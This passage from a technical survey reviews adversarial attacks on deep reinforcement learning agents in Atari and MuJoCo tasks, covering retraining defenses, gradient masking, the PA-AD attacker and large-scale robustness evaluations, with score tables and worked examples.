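The full method achieved this while still playing well on clean frames. Without skipping, it scored 21.0 on Pong, 34.0 on Freeway and 1,286 on BankHeist. In Pong it still won every point under perturbations of 25/255, nearly a tenth of the range from black to white. The comparison puts SA-DQN at a disadvantage because it was trained for perturbations of 1/255.

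The method in the third row of the table is the closest of these to the early experiments. It retrains a finished DQN once on attacked frames, but with a clean target. In Pong this agent averaged 18.0 at 10/255, whereas Zhang and colleagues' directly trained DQN lost every point at 1/255. This difference would be expected if perturbed targets had done much of the damage, but the comparison does not isolate their effect. The two agents also differed in their losses, attacks and training schedules, and the 2022 figures come from the most successful of several training bounds. A clean target was also not enough in every game, since the same procedure scored 0.0 on Freeway at 10/255.

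### The best of several runs

The curriculum method retrains the same agent more than once at the same bound because results can differ greatly between runs. The 2022 paper describes training as relatively unstable both when the agent is retrained at a single bound and when it goes through the stages with one run at each. Small training bounds gave little resistance to stronger attacks, while larger ones made training less stable and improved resistance only slightly.

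The table above can't show how much keeping the best run helps, because the agents with one run per stage started from an ordinary DQN, while those with several started from RADIAL-DQN. A fairer comparison uses RADIAL-DQN's loss throughout, with the same starting agent and settings. In one case each stage had a single run. In the other, the procedure repeated a stage up to three times if the clean score fell below a threshold. These are the scores at 10/255:

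| Game | One run per stage | Up to three runs per stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.6 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 9.7 | 33.4 |
| BankHeist | 59.5 | 1,223.5 |

The same recipe can therefore produce an agent that fails completely under attack or one that is barely affected, depending on which runs it builds on. The Pong score may overstate that network's robustness, because its gradients had almost vanished and gradient attacks may have missed its weaknesses. RoadRunner was more stable, with every stage succeeding at the first attempt in two of the three repetitions of the whole procedure.

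This variation does more harm when training proceeds in stages, because each stage builds on the last. Going from 3/255 to 25/255 in steps of 1/255 takes 22 stages. If each run succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of completing all 22 with one run per stage would be only 0.7%. With three runs per stage, at least one would succeed 99.2% of the time, and the chance of completing all 22 would rise to 84%.

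The extra attempts also take much more training. The 2022 paper gives every method the same 4.5 million frames per run, but 22 stages of three runs each would add up to 297 million. Some of the advantage over SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN may therefore come from the additional training. The reported scores, however, are medians of three complete repetitions, so they do not depend on one lucky sequence.

Mandlekar and colleagues had kept the best of 15 agents for the same reason. Most of the early DQN studies don't report how many agents they trained. If their runs varied as much as those in the 2022 paper, a single recovery at an attack probability of 0.4 and a single failure at 0.8 could both be due to chance. Locating a threshold between them would then take several runs at each probability.

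## How far the robustness carries over to other attacks

An agent that withstands the attack used in its training may still fail under three kinds of change. The attacker can keep the same method but change the perturbation bound. The attacker can switch methods, for example by using PGD against an agent trained on FGSM. The environment can also change while the observations stay accurate, as when a cart gets heavier.

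The studies from 2017 to 2019 did little to test whether robustness carried over to other attacks. The evidence on perturbation size comes from Kos and Song, whose FGSM-retrained A3C agents also withstood larger and smaller FGSM perturbations. They also tested noise-retrained agents against FGSM, but tried nothing stronger. Mandlekar and colleagues trained agents on random shoves and tested them on adversarial ones, and vice versa, but shoves don't perturb observations. Behzadan and Munir changed only the share of attacked frames when they tested their retrained DQNs. Of the groups discussed here, only Fischer and colleagues, at the end of 2019, tested hardened DQNs against a different gradient attack from the one used in training. The Mandlekar and Pattanaik groups tested agents in changed environments, and both found gains when the physics was altered.

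Resistance to FGSM perturbations of other sizes is weak evidence of general robustness, because for a given observation they all point in the same direction. An attacker can move each of an Atari DQN's 28,224 inputs up or down by ε, which allows 2²⁸²²⁴ combinations, and FGSM produces only one of them.

### Gradient masking

FGSM and PGD rely on the network's gradient to find a harmful perturbation. Gradient masking occurs when a defense hides or distorts that gradient but leaves the harmful perturbations in place, so the agent looks more robust than it is.

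For example, suppose a DQN values pushing left 0.6 higher than pushing right, and someone multiplies all its Q-values by 1,000. The agent still makes the same choice on every frame, attacked or not, so it is exactly as easy to mislead. But the usual attack passes the Q-values through a softmax, and with two actions its gradient is

∇ₓ J = p(right) · (∇ₓ Q(right) − ∇ₓ Q(left)).

Multiplying the Q-values by 1,000 lowers p(right) from 0.35 to about e⁻⁶⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient FGSM uses is then also zero, so FGSM leaves the frame unchanged and the agent scores as well as it does without an attack. An attacker can restore the original attack by dividing the Q-values by 1,000.

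A gradient can also point the wrong way. Suppose an agent's observation is a single number, and its preference for left over right changes with the perturbation like this:

| Perturbation | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q(left) − Q(right) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

At the clean observation, the agent's preference for left weakens in the negative direction, so FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves to −0.10, where that preference is even stronger than before. PGD with steps of 0.01 gets stuck at a local minimum of the preference near −0.01. PGD started at 0.05 reaches 0.10, where the agent changes its move.

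FGSM retraining could produce this pattern, because it trains the network at −0.10 and never at 0.10. An FGSM-only test then checks −0.10 again, so it can't distinguish an agent with no harmful perturbations from one whose gradient points away from them. Kos and Song tested their retrained agents only with FGSM, as did Behzadan and Munir, so masking could explain part of the gains in both papers. There is no direct evidence that it did, although Kos and Song's fragmented action maps would be consistent with masking.

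Other attacks can expose gradient masking. A white-box attacker can use any perturbation available to a black-box attacker, including random noise. If noise or a perturbation computed on another network does more harm than the white-box attack, the white-box attack has failed to find a more harmful perturbation that was available to it.

The Carlini-Wagner attack, the optimisation-based method that Lin and colleagues had used in 2017, is another common check. It searches for a small perturbation δ that makes the agent choose some other action t, by minimising

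‖δ‖ + c · max( max Q(s + δ, a) − Q(s + δ, t), −k ), with the inner maximum over all actions a other than t.

The second term falls as the Q-value of t approaches the highest Q-value among the other actions, and stops falling once it exceeds that value by k. The constant c sets the trade-off between keeping the perturbation small and making the attack succeed. This form of the attack compares Q-values directly, so a saturated softmax does not shrink the gradient toward zero. Korkmaz chose the attack to test hardened agents because it had already broken several proposed defenses for classifiers.

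### A DQN retrained on PGD

Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, retrained finished DQNs under PGD, then attacked them with PGD, FGSM and Carlini-Wagner. The early DQN studies lacked this test.

A second DQN controlled the timing, deciding at each frame whether to attack or wait. Its reward was the average of two numbers. One was the share of its attacks that had changed the agent's action, minus the share of frames it had attacked. The other was the loss of score as a fraction of the largest possible loss. It therefore learned to do a lot of damage with few attacks. The procedure had three steps:

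1. Train the agent on clean frames.
2. Freeze the agent and train the attacker to time PGD perturbations against it.
3. Freeze the attacker and continue training the agent under its attacks.

These are the scores, with the last three columns showing the retrained agent under attack:

| Game | Clean, before retraining | Clean, after | PGD | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.9 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 19.2 |
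| Fishing Derby | 30.6 | 31.3 | 30.1 | 27.2 | 10.3 |
| Boxing | 69.6 | 74.7 | 58.6 | 40.7 | 36.3 |
| Seaquest | 1,178 | 1,400 | 1,080 | 980 | 950 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 805 | 1,020 | 660 | 587 | 464 |

Li and colleagues report improvements of 2.32% to 18.90% in clean score, not in score under attack. The range leaves out Ms. Pac-Man, where the gain was about 26.8%. The extra training could account for all of these gains, because there was no control agent that trained for equally long on clean frames.

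In all five games, the retrained agents' scores fell least under PGD, the attack used in their training. In four of the games, their scores fell most under Carlini-Wagner. The difference was largest in Fishing Derby, where the agent lost 4% of its clean score under PGD and 67% under Carlini-Wagner.

On Seaquest, Li and colleagues tested the attacker trained to time PGD attacks with each of the three methods. Before the agent was retrained, the attacker earned a reward of 0.81 with PGD or FGSM and 0.72 with Carlini-Wagner. After retraining, Carlini-Wagner did the most damage and PGD the least. This suggests that the agent learned to handle PGD's perturbations better than the others. The comparison is rough because the attacker's reward also depends on how rarely it attacks, Li and colleagues give no value for ε, and their formula for Carlini-Wagner sets no upper limit on the perturbation.

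Li and colleagues do not list the original agents' attacked scores beside these results, but the attacker's reward indicates the score for Pong. With PGD, this reward was 0.98 out of a possible 1. Neither half of the reward can exceed 1, so both must have been at least about 0.95. The original agent therefore scored about −19 or lower, and the attacker perturbed no more than about 5% of frames. After retraining, the agent scored 19.9 under PGD and almost as much under the other two attacks.

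In Pong, retraining a DQN on perturbed frames made it much more robust, and the gain carried over to other attack methods. The agent may have kept its skill partly because only a small share of frames was attacked; Behzadan and Munir's DQNs also did best at low attack probabilities.

The result depends on an attacker trained against the original agent. Li and colleagues do not mention training a new attacker against the retrained agent, and a new one might have found better times to attack. Each score is an average of only three tests, with no measure of spread.

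### An attacker that plans ahead

FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner look for a perturbation that changes the agent's action now. A more patient attacker might allow a good move now if it leads the agent into a trap later. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, built such an attacker, called PA-AD. (This is a different group from the Sun and colleagues who compared DQN with C51 and QRDQN.)

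PA-AD has two parts. The director is a reinforcement learning agent that decides which action the target should take. The actor, which does no learning, looks for a perturbation that produces this action. Against a DQN, each step works as follows:

1. The director sees the true state and picks an action.
2. The actor searches within the perturbation bound for the observation that most favours this action over the others.
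3. The target acts on that observation, and the game moves on from the true state.
4. The director receives the negative of the target's reward and learns from it.

Like PA-AD, Behzadan and Hsu's learned attacker chose the target's actions, but it could impose them directly. PA-AD has to induce them with a small perturbation, so it tests both how easily an agent can be made to choose wrong actions and how much those actions reduce its reward.

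An earlier learned attack, by Zhang and colleagues, outputs the whole false observation, which for an Atari agent means thousands of numbers. PA-AD's director chooses among at most 18 actions. Sun and colleagues prove that the best director produces the strongest possible attack, but only if the actor solves its search exactly. In practice the actor approximates the solution with FGSM or PGD, so even PA-AD can miss the worst case.

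The attack was very effective against ordinary DQNs. With ε = 0.0002, a twentieth of one grey level, the agent lost every point in Pong. Huang and colleagues' attack, which makes the agent's preferred action less likely, left it with a score of −10, and random noise of the same size did no harm.

Sun and colleagues then attacked SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN agents that the designers of those methods had trained. They found these agents "much harder to attack than vanilla agents" in Atari games, and replaced FGSM with 30 steps of PGD in every attack. The table gives average scores over 50 games. The preferred-action attack is Huang and colleagues', and the worst-action attack follows Pattanaik and colleagues:

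| Agent and game | ε | Clean | Random noise | Preferred-action attack | Worst-action attack | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN, RoadRunner | 1/255 | 46,440 | 45,032 | 40,422 | 42,790 | 38,652 |
| SA-DQN, BankHeist | 1/255 | 1,237 | 1,236 | 1,235 | 1,237 | 1,237 |
| RADIAL-DQN, RoadRunner | 1/255 | 39,102 | 41,584 | 41,824 | 40,572 | 38,214 |
| RADIAL-DQN, RoadRunner | 3/255 | 39,102 | 23,766 | 9,808 | 39,866 | 1,366 |
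| RADIAL-DQN, BankHeist | 3/255 | 1,060 | 1,011 | 801 | 842 | 397 |

At a perturbation size of 1/255, the robustness carried over well to an attack that neither method had used in training. RADIAL-DQN was also claimed to withstand perturbations of 3/255, but at that size PA-AD cut its RoadRunner score by 97%.

The worst-action attack did not lower that same RoadRunner agent's score at 3/255, although random noise of equal size lowered it by more than a third. A test with this attack alone would have made the agent look fully robust. The attack may have failed because the gradient was a poor guide to an effective perturbation, or because it targeted an action it could not make the agent choose and so left the agent's choice unchanged.

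Sun and colleagues suggest that hardened Atari agents are difficult to attack because a small perturbation must switch the agent from one distinct action to another. But ordinary DQNs also choose among distinct actions and are easy to attack, so this can't explain the difference. Sun and colleagues also point out that both kinds of agent received one frame at a time and that the SA-DQN agents had fewer actions than usual. These simplifications can make robust training easier.

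SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN keep attacks out of the value target, so their results do not show how the 2017 retraining would have fared against PA-AD. A closer comparison is an experiment on BankHeist, in which Sun and colleagues trained A2C agents directly under attack:

| A2C agent | Clean | Preferred-action attack, 1/255 | PA-AD, 1/255 | PA-AD, 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,228 | 972 | 436 | 284 |
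| Trained under the preferred-action attack | 948 | 927 | 704 | 521 |
| Trained under the attack that most shifts the action probabilities | 743 | 702 | 529 | 403 |

Both agents trained under attack did better against PA-AD than the ordinary agent at both perturbation sizes, although Sun and colleagues call such training unreliable against strong attacks. The agent trained under the preferred-action attack lost 2% of its clean score to that attack and 26% to PA-AD at 1/255, so part of its resistance carried over. Its clean score was 23% lower than the ordinary agent's. These results come from one game and from A2C agents, not DQNs.

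### What else changes in a hardened network

A network can become more robust to small perturbations but worse in other ways. In *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions* (2021), Korkmaz compared ordinary Double DQNs with ones trained by SA-DQN, which is also a later method than the 2017 retraining.

Korkmaz forced each agent to take its second-best action in a certain share of states and measured the performance drop:

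P = (clean score − score with forced actions) / (clean score − lowest possible score).

If the clean score is 1,200, the lowest possible score is 0 and the agent scores 660 with forced actions, the drop, P, is 0.45. The hardened agents had larger drops than the ordinary ones. On BankHeist, the ordinary agent's drop stayed below 0.55 even when it had to take its second-best action in a large share of states.

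Korkmaz concludes that ordinary training gives more accurate values than adversarial training for actions other than the best one. The proposed reason is that adversarial training optimizes for keeping the best action ranked first rather than for accurate values. This explanation fits the SA-DQN penalty, which can push two nearly equal values apart.

But the experiment doesn't compare the values with the returns that follow each action. The hardened agents may have ranked their actions just as well but been worse at recovering from a poor one. Under either explanation, a hardened agent could lose more when an attack succeeds, because it has then taken an action it did not prefer. Each result also averages only ten episodes.

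In the other 2021 study, Korkmaz used the Carlini-Wagner attack to find the smallest perturbation that changed the agent's action, then split it into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies are smooth changes over large areas of the screen, and high frequencies are fine patterns that vary from pixel to pixel. For the hardened agents, the perturbations contained more low frequencies in all three games tested. These agents might therefore cope worse with some changes in the environment, such as a change in lighting, which is also smooth over a large area, but the experiment did not test this.

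Korkmaz also blackened one pixel at a time and recorded how much value the agent would lose through any resulting change of action. The ratio ‖K‖₁ / ‖K‖₂, where K is the resulting map, measures how widely the sensitivity spreads. If n pixels matter equally and the rest do not matter at all, the ratio is √n, so squaring it gives an effective number of sensitive pixels, out of 7,056:

| Game | Ordinary agent | Hardened agent |
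|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 2,887 | 419 |
| BankHeist | 1,475 | 24 |
| RoadRunner | 1,099 | 128 |
| Pong | 2,480 | 4 |

The hardened agents' sensitivity was concentrated in far fewer pixels. In RoadRunner and Freeway, Korkmaz found that new sensitive areas had replaced old ones. In BankHeist, the pattern stayed similar and included the fuel gauge. The ratio measures only how concentrated the sensitivity is, not how strong, so these figures do not show that hardened agents are easier to harm. Blackening a pixel is also a far larger change than the 1/255 they were trained on.

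Korkmaz also reports that the Carlini-Wagner attack changed hardened agents' actions with perturbations smaller than 1/255, and describes this as overcoming Zhang and colleagues' certified defense. However, Zhang and colleagues' proofs apply only to particular networks and frames. The proofs covered fewer than half of the frames in RoadRunner, but every frame checked in Freeway. For Freeway, then, either Korkmaz used a different network or different frames, or one of the calculations was wrong.

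### Testing against thousands of attackers

Learned attackers such as PA-AD have settings, including learning rates, and a badly tuned attacker makes a defense look more robust than it is. To measure how much tuning matters, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou attacked six hardened agents with PA-AD at 432 combinations of settings in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (September 2026), and listed the strongest 5% against each agent. The lists overlapped little, so settings that work well against one defense may work badly against another.

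They therefore trained 2,328 attackers against each agent, where earlier studies had used roughly 30 to 200:

- 1,296 used PA-AD.
- 600 used Zhang and colleagues' method of learning the whole false observation.
- 432 used Robust SARSA, which trains a new Q-network on the finished agent's behaviour and looks for observations that lead to low-valued actions.

Andam and colleagues judge an agent by its return under the strongest attacker, or by its average return over the worst few per cent of attackers. The overall average can hide catastrophic failures, as it did in one comparison of five agents, where the agent ranked first by both mean and median failed under some attackers. Random searches over 7 to 56 settings would take much less computation than the full search, but they never found a stronger attack.

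Their own defense, Advis, trains PPO agents without running any attacks. It estimates how well the agent would do under attack from episodes it has already played. For each action taken, it calculates a worst-case probability, which is the lowest an attacker could cause if the action was good and the highest if it was bad. It then weights the episode's return by

ρ = Π π_worst(a | s) / π_old(a | s), with the product over all steps.

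Here π_old is the policy that played the episode. Suppose an episode had two steps, both with good actions, and earned 100 points. If an attack could lower the probabilities of those actions from 0.5 to 0.25 and from 0.4 to 0.3, the weight is (0.25/0.5) × (0.3/0.4) = 0.375, and the episode counts as 37.5 points. The average over many episodes estimates the return under attack, and training penalises a low estimate or a large gap between it and the ordinary return. Over long episodes, the weight can shrink to almost zero or grow very large, so Advis uses short stretches of play and raises ε gradually.

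The table shows each agent's clean return, then its return under the strongest attacker. SA-Reg is the PPO counterpart of the SA-DQN penalty. SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA alternate between training the agent and training a learned attacker, and WocaR-RL trains an extra network to estimate worst-case values:

| Defense | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
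| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Advis had the highest worst-case return in all three tasks, though its lead over RADIAL on HalfCheetah is small compared with the variation between episodes. It had the lowest clean return on Hopper. On Walker2d, SA-Reg did better than Advis on average when the comparison included more than the worst 2% of attackers.

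SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA are the closest of these defenses to the early retraining because their agents train under attack. Both did badly against the strongest attackers in most tasks, but the wider search may not be the only reason. Andam and colleagues rewrote the older methods, trained every agent for just 2 million steps, and tested each defense without the extra penalty that earlier versions of SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA used.

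Rewriting the older code revealed an error in SA-Reg's search for harmful observations. The search starts at the true observation, where the gradient is zero, and needs random noise to move away. The original code added far too little noise early in training, and most later projects copied the error. As a result, the search can miss harmful perturbations, which is similar to the effect of gradient masking but has a different cause.

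Andam and colleagues also varied the perturbation size in the Robust SARSA attack. Advis was the best defense in this comparison, but on Walker2d, where training used a bound of 0.05, doubling the perturbation to 0.1 cut its worst return from 3,190 to 910. At 0.075, its worst return was 1,936.

Testing the six defenses took about 8,292 processor-hours per task, or nearly a year on a single processor core. Andam and colleagues chose simulated control tasks partly to make such extensive tests possible. They tested PPO and, in a smaller comparison, A3C, but did not test DQNs or use Atari games.
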